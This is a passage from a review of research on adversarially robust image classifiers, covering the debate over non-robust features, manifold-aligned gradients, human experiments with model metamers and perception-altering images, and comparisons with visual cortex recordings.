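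To find out whether real photographs contain useful features that people can't see, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary photographs.
2. Take each training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
3. Perturb the photograph slightly until the network labels it "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog.
4. Label it "cat", and train a new network from scratch on the resulting collection.
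5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, such as labelling every dog a cat. If a network trained on this second version learned from what people can see, it would call every dog in the test a cat.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
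|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify normal photographs, even though people see nothing in them.

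Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove such patterns. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's representation of it matched that of the photograph. A network given ordinary training on these images had good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they made the images with a standard network instead, the trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on what the training images contain as well as how the network learns.

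To connect all this to gradients, they analysed two classes whose images follow normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. The best classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, so it favours directions in which the images vary little, even if the classes barely differ there. Training against ℓ2 perturbations leaves the mean alone but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

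where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. In effect, the classifier treats every direction as noisier than it is, which matters most for the directions with little noise. Suppose the means are ±1 on one pixel with variance 1, and ±0.1 on another with variance 0.01. The standard gradient is proportional to (1, 10), which is 79 degrees away from the line joining the two class means. With λ = 1, the robust gradient is proportional to about (0.38, 0.09), only 8 degrees away. Following it turns a typical member of one class into something like a typical member of the other, as large perturbations of robust models do.

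### Are adversarial examples features or bugs?

The mislabelled-image experiment drew several published objections. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that when the new labels are random, perturbing a photograph towards "cat" can also add a faint trace of a visible cat feature. A linear classifier using only ten demonstrably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after Goh trained it on the random-label images, so some of the original result came from robust features. After training on the images with consistent wrong labels, it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% in the table is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%.

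Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must work on unaltered photographs, which was the original claim.

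*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) found perturbations that contain no such features. The method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still give the right answer. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. A network trained on the resulting mislabelled images got just 2.5% of normal photographs right. It gave 75.9% of them the wrong label that similar-looking images had carried in training, which is what a person would have learned from those images.

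Nakkiran's repetition of the original experiment also gave less clear-cut results. With the usual ℓ∞ attack, the new network gave 23.7% of normal photographs the correct label and 40.4% the wrong label that training had paired with their visible content. With an ℓ2 attack, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. How much networks rely on invisible features rather than visible ones evidently depends on the details of the attack.

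Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing the bugs won't eliminate the vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates "adversarial bugs" from perturbations that exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which non-robust features count as useful only if a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

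Nakkiran's more basic objection to the definition is that, under it, every dataset has non-robust features. Any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one by changing its values only where no real image falls. The new feature agrees with the old one on every real image, but a small step away from those images can reverse it. Nakkiran pictures a standard network's gradient as having two parts, one that points towards images of another class and a random one that points away from all realistic images. The geometric explanation also starts by dividing the gradient into these two parts.

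### Directions that lead away from photographs

Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all images, and researchers often treat that part as a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Some small changes to a photograph keep it on this surface, such as turning a dog's head slightly, while others move it off, such as adding static.

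Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, call a model off-manifold robust if its output f responds much less to changes that leave the surface than to changes in general:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big[f(x+u)-f(x)\big]^2}\;\le\;\rho$$

Here u is random noise and u_off is the part of it at right angles to the manifold. For very small noise of variance σ², the expected squared change in output is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. The top of the fraction involves only the off-manifold part of the gradient, so the fraction becomes

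$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

This is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from the part pointing away from the manifold. If the on-manifold part has length 1 and the off-manifold part has length 3, the share is 90%, and a picture of the gradient will mostly show the off-manifold part. Cutting the off-manifold part to length 0.5 lowers the share to 20%.

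Srinivas and colleagues present as a theorem that a model's gradients lie along the manifold exactly when small changes that move an image off the manifold barely affect the model's output, but this is close to a restatement. It's harder to explain why adversarial training should align gradients with the manifold, since it penalises sensitivity equally in every direction.

Their answer is that the penalty meets resistance in some directions and not in others. For a small ℓ2 budget, the worst-case loss is approximately

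$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

so adversarial training roughly amounts to ordinary training plus a charge for steep gradients. Srinivas and colleagues analyse a close relative that charges for the squared length, which splits neatly into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. A network needs some on-manifold slope, because it has to change its answer somewhere between a dog and a cat. Off-manifold slope does nothing for accuracy, since there are no photographs in those directions, so training can remove it for free. Ordinary training charges nothing for slope as such, which fits the finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites, that a standard classifier's gradients can change without affecting its loss.

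This argument is exact for linear models. Penalising the squared weights makes the weight vector a linear combination of the training images, so it has no component at right angles to the data. For deep networks the argument is only a plausible sketch, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. It also fits ℓ2 training better than ℓ∞ training, which penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, because that sum doesn't split in this way.

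### The link to generative models

The geometric account also says something about what the remaining gradient should look like. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best classifier anyone could build, and it requires perfect knowledge of how each class generates images. With equally common classes, it assigns an image x to class y with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)}$$

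Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

Each term on the right is a score, the direction in which changing the pixels would most quickly make the image more probable. The ideal classifier's gradient is therefore the direction towards a more probable dog image minus the direction towards a more probable image of any kind. Diffusion models generate images by estimating scores. A network estimates the clean version of a noisy image, and subtracting the noisy image from that estimate and dividing by the noise variance gives the estimated score. If adversarial training brings a classifier's gradient closer to the ideal classifier's, it's less surprising that the classifier can generate pictures of dogs.

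These formulas need probabilities for images off the manifold, where the true probability is zero. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a slightly noisy version of the distribution, which gives every image some probability. They also divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the rest, and prove that the Bayes-optimal gradient is zero on the distractor. If the task is to classify animals and the backgrounds are unrelated to the label, this gradient would highlight the animal and be zero on the grass behind it. With many diverse classes, though, backgrounds usually carry information about the label, so the whole image may count as signal.

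Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* using energy, which is low for images a model treats as probable. They define the energy of an image and a label as the negative of the network's raw score for that label. During adversarial training, an attack finds a nearby image with high energy for the correct label, and the weight update then lowers that energy. Around a CIFAR-10 photograph, energy was lower and changed less sharply for an adversarially trained classifier than for a standard one, so changing an image to lower its energy was less likely to lead far from realistic images.

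If adversarial training works by finding high-energy neighbours, random noise should work too, only less efficiently. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images. Classifiers trained with noise of strength 24/255 generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. At 8/255 the objects were hard to make out, even though accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) noted that adversarial training resembles the training of energy-based generative models, since both use gradients to search for images and then adjust the weights to counteract the search. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) puts the two into a single probabilistic framework.

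However, training doesn't require a classifier to get energies right. Adding the same amount to all the class scores for an image changes its energy but leaves every class probability the same, so neither ordinary nor adversarial training penalizes the change. Zhu and colleagues found that the overall energy of images did not consistently improve during adversarial training, and they generated better pictures by leaving that term out. They describe the useful energy landscape as a by-product.

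### What happens when robustness increases

To test their account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, randomized smoothing or a gradient penalty, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They perturbed photographs along the manifold or at right angles to it, and measured how much the classifiers' outputs changed.

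Standard networks were more sensitive to changes that moved an image off the manifold than to changes along it. As training put more weight on robustness, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity at first stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity also began to fall, and accuracy fell steeply with it. This happened with every training method.

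They also compared each network's gradients with the score from a diffusion model. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. They call these three ranges weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. An excessively robust network does not respond even to changes that turn one class into another, so its gradients lose their content. They found the same decline on 64×64 ImageNet images. This decline may help explain why the networks of Aggarwal and colleagues located birds best at the smallest training budget, although that peak came much earlier than expected from a simple version of this account.

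Srinivas and colleagues also tested whether robust networks ignore distractors. They added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, then put noise on only the digit or only the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for a robust network.

The comparison with the score is a weak point in the evidence on gradients. The similarity measure, LPIPS, compares the activity that two images produce in AlexNet, an older network. It matches human judgments of image similarity fairly well, but nobody validated it on pictures of gradients here, and the comparison had no human participants. The score is also an imperfect proxy for the Bayes-optimal gradient, because it includes directions that make an image more realistic without making its class clearer.

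Later papers rely on this account with varying confidence. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to define a perceptual distance between images, on the grounds that their gradients follow the manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) calls the account "a possible explanation" of why attackers can reconstruct private training images more easily from robust models. The gradients of its adversarially trained face-recognition models traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

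### From the image distribution to human perception

The arguments so far relate gradients to the distribution of images. Srinivas and colleagues relate them to perception by hypothesising that people recognise a gradient if and only if it lies on the manifold of the signal. The toy task shows how this hypothesis can fail. The 10,000 weak features are signal because they carry information about the label, and the Bayes-optimal classifier relies mainly on them. In a typical image, they together shift the log odds by 18, compared with 2.9 for the strong feature. But each weak feature shifts by only 0.03 under noise of 1, which nobody could see.

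The toy task doesn't fit the geometric account either. The strong feature is always exactly +1 or −1, so the data lie on two parallel sheets. Noise in the weak features spreads the data across each sheet, and only a change in the strong feature moves a point off it. If the account were right, robust training would make a classifier less sensitive to the strong feature. Instead, it moves the gradient from the weak features to the strong one. Adversarial training seems to have two separate effects, removing sensitivity to directions that contain no photographs and to real cues that are faint. Only the first effect brings a network closer to the ideal classifier. The mislabelled-image experiment suggests that photographs do contain such faint cues, though it doesn't show how much of a standard network's gradient comes from them.

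Which cues count as faint depends on the norm. If the attacker in the toy task has an ℓ2 budget of 2 instead of a limit on each feature, it can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, and a classifier that relies on that feature drops to 0% accuracy. The same budget spread over the 10,000 weak features shifts each by only 0.02, and averaging them still gives 84% accuracy, so the invisible cues are now more robust than the strong one.

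Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust gradients look humanlike because people chose a set of perturbations they expect other people to ignore. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe robustness as depending on a "human-selected notion of similarity". But pixel norms only roughly capture what people ignore. Moving a photograph one pixel sideways is hardly noticeable, yet it can change the values along sharp edges by far more than the usual budgets allow. Engstrom and colleagues agree that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small subset of the changes a model should withstand.

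Robust training flattens a network's response around photographs, but it evidently doesn't stop the network from confidently labelling images far away from them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimated the number of independent directions in which images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, the estimate was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. When the search for such images started from random noise, it usually ended in something that still looked like noise. Even in a network with 71% robust accuracy, only a few classes, such as deer, dog and horse, gave recognisable pictures.

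Even a perfect fit to the image distribution would not guarantee humanlike vision. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the same architecture on different mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modelling their distribution. They compared the networks with people on six kinds of test, including judgments of glossiness, the choice between shape and texture, and the image regions people find informative. On every test, some mixture of the two goals matched people better than modelling the distribution alone did, and the best mixture was often close to half and half.

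## Experiments in which people judge images made by models

If a robust model represents images more like people do, images made with it should affect people in predictable ways. Experimenters have asked people to name images that a model can't distinguish from a photograph, to categorise photographs altered using a model, and to learn unfamiliar categories from altered examples. Unlike most of the early inspections, these experiments collect responses from people other than the researchers under fixed conditions, and they usually include a standard model for comparison.

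### Images that a model can't tell apart

Any recognition system has to ignore some differences between images, such as the direction of the light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks ignore the same differences as people. They made model metamers with the same kind of search that Engstrom and colleagues used to match two images' representations, but applied it at many stages of each network. The search starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels until the image produces nearly the same activity at the chosen stage as a photograph does. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than two random photographs' activities match each other, and only if the network gave the metamer and its photograph the same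 label. Each stage works only from the output of the stage before, so a match at one stage carries through to all later ones, although activity at earlier stages can still differ.

If a network discards only information that people also ignore when they recognise objects, its metamer of a dog photograph may look different from the photograph, but people should still see a dog. If they see static, the network has discarded information that people need. Feather and colleagues didn't require metamers to be indistinguishable from the photograph, because people can notice differences that don't affect the category, such as a changed background. Passing the test proves little on its own. A network that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the photograph itself.

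In each of the main experiments, about 20 people saw photographs and metamers, each followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose among 16 object categories. Metamers from the early stages of standard networks looked much like the original photographs. Recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and came close to chance (about 6%) at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks, including the two that led a benchmark for predicting neural responses at the time. People's wrong answers had no reliable pattern. Neither training without labels nor training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, solved the problem.

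Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks, and people recognised each one's metamers significantly more often than those of the matching standard network. The gain was large compared with the variation among participants. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't produce this gain. Penalising rough images during the search made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but still harder than a robust network's. Adversarially trained speech networks mostly showed a similar gain when people tried to identify words, so the effect isn't limited to vision.

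Metamers from the late stages of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Their scores also somewhat overstate how recognisable they were, because a person choosing among 16 options can do better than chance with a severely distorted image.

### Is robustness the cause?

The evidence that robustness itself makes metamers recognisable is mixed. Across 26 visual networks, more robust networks tended to have more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.73), but most of that correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. When Feather and colleagues looked at 25 adversarially trained networks that varied widely in robustness, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A sample of 25 networks could easily miss a modest relationship, though it would probably have revealed a strong one.

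They also compared two networks that owe some robustness to their architecture. LowpassAlexNet blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which avoids a distortion called aliasing. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on V1 and was trained with noise added to their responses. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers substantially more often, mainly at the intermediate stages.

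This makes sense because the two properties concern different sets of images. A network is robust if changes too small for people to see don't change the label it gives. It passes the metamer test if people give the same label to images that it can't tell apart. A classifier that called every image "dog" would be perfectly robust but would fail the metamer test, because all images would be metamers at its output.

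Feather and colleagues conclude that each standard network has idiosyncratic invariances, shared with neither people nor other networks, and that adversarial training removes some of them. Other networks, like people, failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of standard networks, but they did better with those of robust networks. Across 219 network stages, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones that people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) fits this account. Its late-stage metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but a search that switched between several networks every few steps could produce natural-looking, recognisable ones. This is because an image that has to match several networks can't depend on invariances that only one of them has.

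Individual people might also have idiosyncratic invariances. Nobody can make a metamer for an individual person, because that would require access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have idiosyncratic invariances, since changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks.

### The search affects the verdict

A network's metamers of a photograph form a large set, and that set always contains at least one recognisable image, the photograph itself. What people end up judging depends on which members the search finds. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, added a term to the search to see how much this matters:

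$$L(x)=\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2}+\lambda R(x)$$

Here g is the activity at the chosen stage, x_t is the photograph and x is the image being adjusted. λ sets the weight of the added term R. With R = 0, this is the search that Feather and colleagues used. A second version of R favours smooth images, which tend to look more natural. A third favours images that look as different as possible from the photograph, as estimated by LPIPS, the network-based measure of perceived similarity that Srinivas and colleagues used on gradients.

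Their human tests used only the plain search. Three online workers judged whether each of 100 generated images per network looked more like the original photograph or the random noise it started from. They chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 5.3% for a standard one. This task is much easier than the one Feather and colleagues used, which may explain why they found incomplete recognition. An image only has to look more like a dog photograph than like static, even if nobody could name the animal. In a harder task, people matched each generated image to one of three similar photographs and were right 97% of the time for the robust network.

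To compare the searches, Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS in place of people.

| Network | Plain search | Search favouring natural-looking images | Search favouring dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, robust | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, standard | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
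| CIFAR-10 VGG16, robust | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |

Each percentage is the share of generated images that are closer to the photograph than to the noise, as measured by LPIPS. The robust ResNet-50 scored only about half as high on LPIPS as it did with human judges, but both measures showed a large gap between robust and standard networks. The last column is partly circular, because LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score the result. It still shows that robust networks can treat two images as equivalent when they are very different by LPIPS.

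The VGG16 row is also evidence against the idea that robustness explains everything. VGG16 classified 48.4% of attacked images correctly, only slightly fewer than the robust ResNet-18's 50.9%. But people matched VGG16's images to the photograph 38.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the ResNet-18's.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for a network's invariances without following gradients, and its results were more favourable to standard networks than those from metamers. Other networks recognised the images it generated from the late stages of standard networks far more often than they recognised metamers from the same kind of network, even though the new images were further from the original photographs. This comparison tested recognition by networks, not by people.

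Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. The unrecognisable images exist regardless, but uneven sampling could exaggerate or shrink the differences between networks. The safest reading is that adversarial training makes unrecognisable matches much harder to find when the search starts from noise, but doesn't eliminate them.

### Judging similarity

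Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, used a stricter test of whether people could tell such images from the originals at all. They suspected that robust features might resemble peripheral vision, which seems to keep a rough summary of local texture but lose exact positions. Twelve people fixed their eyes on the centre of a screen while images appeared for a tenth of a second at various distances from it. In one task, they picked the odd one out of three images. In the other, they decided which of two peripheral images matched one they had just seen at the centre.

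People could almost always distinguish a standard network's images from the original photographs, wherever the images appeared. With a robust network's images, their performance dropped towards chance as the images moved further from the centre of gaze. The same happened with images from an established model of peripheral vision, but Harrington and Deza had adjusted that model so that its images were about as distorted as the robust network's, which weakens the comparison. The result shows that people tend to miss the robust network's distortions away from the centre of gaze, but not that the network performs the same computations as peripheral vision.

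Similarity judgments can also be used to test models on unoptimised images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used two existing datasets in which people saw a reference image and chose which of two others was more like it. NIGHTS contains detailed synthetic images that differ in, for example, pose, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. To make the same choice, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network's choice is the image whose embedding is closest in direction to the reference's.

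Croce and colleagues started from CLIP and from DINO, which learns from images alone rather than from images and captions. They then made the networks robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One method, TeCoA, uses ImageNet labels. The other, FARE, uses no labels and minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

where φ_orig is the original network's embedding and φ the new one's. The new network learns to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original network gave the clean image.

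| Network | Agreement with people, NIGHTS | Agreement with people, BAPPS | NIGHTS, under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, standard | 87.2% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, robust (FARE) | 90.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CLIP, robust (TeCoA) | 92.3% | 74.1% | 81.9% |
| DINO, standard | 90.2% | 71.5% | 1.1% |
| DINO, robust (FARE) | 90.9% | 74.4% | 72.2% |

These CLIP networks use the ConvNeXt-B architecture. The robust versions of the three other CLIP architectures also agreed with people more often, although they classified clean images less accurately.

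The improvement with FARE must come from training on perturbed images rather than from extra training on ImageNet, because without perturbations the FARE loss would be zero from the start and the network would have nothing to learn. This doesn't show whether random perturbations would work as well.

The advantage on NIGHTS largely disappeared once Croce and colleagues trained the networks on human choices from that collection. Standard CLIP then reached 95.4%, compared with 95.3% and 95.0% for the robust versions. Standard CLIP evidently already had the information needed to match people on NIGHTS, and it learned to weight that information properly from a modest amount of human data. The robust versions still led by about 3.5 points on BAPPS, which wasn't part of this extra training.

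### Changing the category people see

While metamers test what a model ignores, other experiments test whether people respond to the same image changes as a model. Earlier work had used robust networks to find small image changes that strongly affect neurons in monkeys. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, looked for small changes that strongly affect human judgments. They altered photographs using a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Across the experiments, 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab.

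Most of the results concern image changes with an ℓ2 distance of up to 30. That is ten times the usual limit in adversarial training, and enough to shift every pixel value by about 8% of the range from black to white. It is still small compared with the distance of about 130 between two typical ImageNet photographs, and Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random noise of this size doesn't stop people from recognising objects.

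In the first experiment, the search drove the network away from the correct label. With the network trained at a budget of 3, changes of size 30 led people to give an answer other than the original category about 90% of the time. Changes of the same size from the standard network had very little effect. In the second experiment, the search aimed for a particular wrong category, and people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. The standard network's changes had no targeted effect, nor did blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal within the same budget.

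The method also worked when Gaziv and colleagues started from arbitrary internet pictures, and people chose the target 55% of the time. When the starting point was pure noise, they chose it 70% of the time, though the images weren't convincing for some targets. Changes aimed at two categories often led people to split their answers between them. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse.

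More robust networks weren't always better at steering people's answers. The network trained at a budget of 3 had much stronger effects on people than the one trained at 1, but the one trained at 10 needed slightly larger image changes than the one trained at 3 to start steering their answers. This resembles the finding by Srinivas and colleagues that gradients are most informative at intermediate robustness, although three training budgets are too few to locate a peak. Networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget steered people significantly less well than those trained with an ℓ2 budget.

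Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that even subtle adversarial perturbations from other sources can influence people. But a small shift in judgment is a much weaker effect than turning a dog into a frog for most viewers.

The choice of answers also matters. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) re-examined claims that people can guess how networks label adversarial images. Much of the agreement between people and networks seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, helped by the limited choice of answers. When the experimenters controlled for this and for how they had selected the images, agreement fell to nearly chance. Gaziv and colleagues gave people nine options, so some of the 60% may reflect such guesses. The comparison with the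 standard network is more reliable, because people had the same options there.

Reznik and colleagues caution that successful steering shows only partial overlap between people and the model, and this experiment contains evidence that the two have different category boundaries. Because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, Gaziv and colleagues made the comparison fairer by testing the altered images on a second robust network with different starting weights. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's classifications as much as that network's. Suppose the network usually stops classifying an image as a dog at a distance of 10 from the original, and people stop at 20. They would usually disagree about an image at 15 but agree about one at 30, so a test at 30 alone would miss the difference.

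This kind of search also tests only a few ways of changing each photograph, all determined by the model. Controversial stimuli test the boundaries more directly.

### Teaching people with altered images

Altering a photograph to favour the correct category might help people recognise what it shows. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs to raise a robust ResNet-50's raw score for the correct category, and tested 62 people on 16 familiar kinds of animal. Each image appeared for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on those altered by an ℓ2 distance of 20. Three off-the-shelf methods for improving contrast, lighting or colour had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more.

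The same score predicted which unaltered photographs people would find hard. If we pick one correct and one incorrect response at random, the network's score is higher for the correct one about 72% of the time. Talbot and colleagues report that the score predicted difficulty better than the best earlier methods.

They then combined the two uses to teach people categories they didn't know: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of colon tissue. Participants practised on 128 images with feedback. In the assisted group, the first images were among the easiest 10% and had alterations of size 8. Over six blocks of practice, the images became harder and the alterations faded. Everyone then took a test without feedback on 40 unaltered, randomly chosen images.

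Assisted learners scored 60% on moths, compared with 47% for those who practised on ordinary images. Chance was 25%, so the assisted learners' margin above chance was 57.6% larger. It was 72.3% larger for skin lesions and 33.1% larger for colon tissue, and assisted learners spent 20% to 23% less time practising. The test images were unaltered, so people must have learned something that carried over to ordinary images. This is better evidence that people and models share features than a higher score on altered images would be.

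But alteration wasn't the only thing that worked.

| Practice images | Moth test | Skin lesion test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with alterations fading | 58% | 45% |
| The same, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| The same, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Altered and from easy to hard | 60% | 47% |

Showing easier images, in no particular order, worked about as well as altering images. Combining the two methods wasn't significantly better than using the better one alone. Nobody practised on images altered by a standard network, so the learning experiments don't show how much of the benefit depended on the network being robust. Evidence that robustness is needed has to come from experiments like those of Gaziv and colleagues.

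Some alterations also showed how the categories the network had learned differ from the real ones. With large alterations, images of benign moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which are easier to tell from melanoma but vary much less than real benign moles. The training photographs were mostly of pale skin, so people who learn from the altered images might look for melanoma as it appears on pale skin and miss it on darker skin.

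*Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models* (Talbot, 2026) tested the method on its intended users in a randomised trial with 147 first-year pathology residents, 121 of whom were included in the main analysis. The residents learned to classify prostate and breast tissue. The assisted group practised on easier cases first, and after each answer could switch between the original images and versions with exaggerated features. The network altered each image in one large step instead of many small ones, to avoid adding structures that weren't there.

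| Test | Assisted group | Ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, immediately | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Prostate, after two weeks | 68.9% | 66.4% |
| Breast, immediately | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Breast, after two weeks | 58.6% | 53.2% |

Only the immediate prostate difference and the delayed breast difference were statistically significant after correction for four comparisons. It's hard to see why assistance would help immediately with one tissue and only later with the other, so the exact pattern may be partly chance. The assisted group still scored higher in all four tests, but by much less than the online learners had.

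## Predicting recorded brain responses

Unlike people's judgments of images, brain recordings can show which stages of the visual system a network resembles. In most of these comparisons, researchers test networks against existing recordings. Robust networks have a fairly clear advantage in V1. In V4 the advantage depends on the training budget and the images, and one measure that combines V4 and IT shows no advantage.

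### Primary visual cortex

Kong and colleagues compared 26 standard networks with 14 robust ones on their 166 V1 neurons. Networks that were more accurate under weak attacks tended to predict the neurons' responses better, with a correlation of 0.772 across all 40 networks. The correlation was 0.696 when the team used a different method to fit the linear map from network to neurons.

Networks with different architectures differ in many ways besides robustness, so comparisons within one architecture are better evidence of whether robustness itself improves prediction. Robust versions of ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 both predicted V1 responses significantly better than the standard versions. For ResNet-50, the improvement held for most individual neurons.

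A small amount of adversarial training produced the whole gain. Predictivity rose as the ℓ2 training budget increased from zero to about 0.5, then levelled off. Training at that budget lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by less than 3 points. The high correlation across the 40 networks therefore doesn't mean that every further increase in robustness improves the match to V1. Recognisable gradients also appear after only a little adversarial training.

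To explain the gain, Kong and colleagues first looked at the eigenspectrum. Principal component analysis breaks down a population's responses to many images into separate patterns of activity, ordered by how much each varies from image to image. The eigenspectrum is the list of these variances. In V1 they fall off roughly as a power law:

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Here λₙ is the variance of the nth pattern. If α is 1, the hundredth pattern has 1% of the variance of the first, and if α is 0.5, it has 10%. Later patterns tend to reflect finer image details, so a small α means fine details drive a large share of the activity. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 and developed a theory in which, if α is below 1, tiny changes to an image can cause arbitrarily large changes in the responses.

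In macaque V1, the exponent α was at least 1, though 166 neurons are too few to estimate it precisely. The networks had exponents well below 1. A robust network generally had a slightly higher exponent than a standard one with the same architecture, as the theory suggests. But across all 40 networks, the exponent correlated only weakly with robust accuracy (0.362), and the correlation wasn't significant when Kong and colleagues used the other fitting method to choose each network's V1 layer.

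Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, tested the role of the eigenspectrum more directly. They showed that the error in predicting neurons, after fitting the map on p images, is approximately

$$E(p)=\sum_i W_i\,E_i(p)$$

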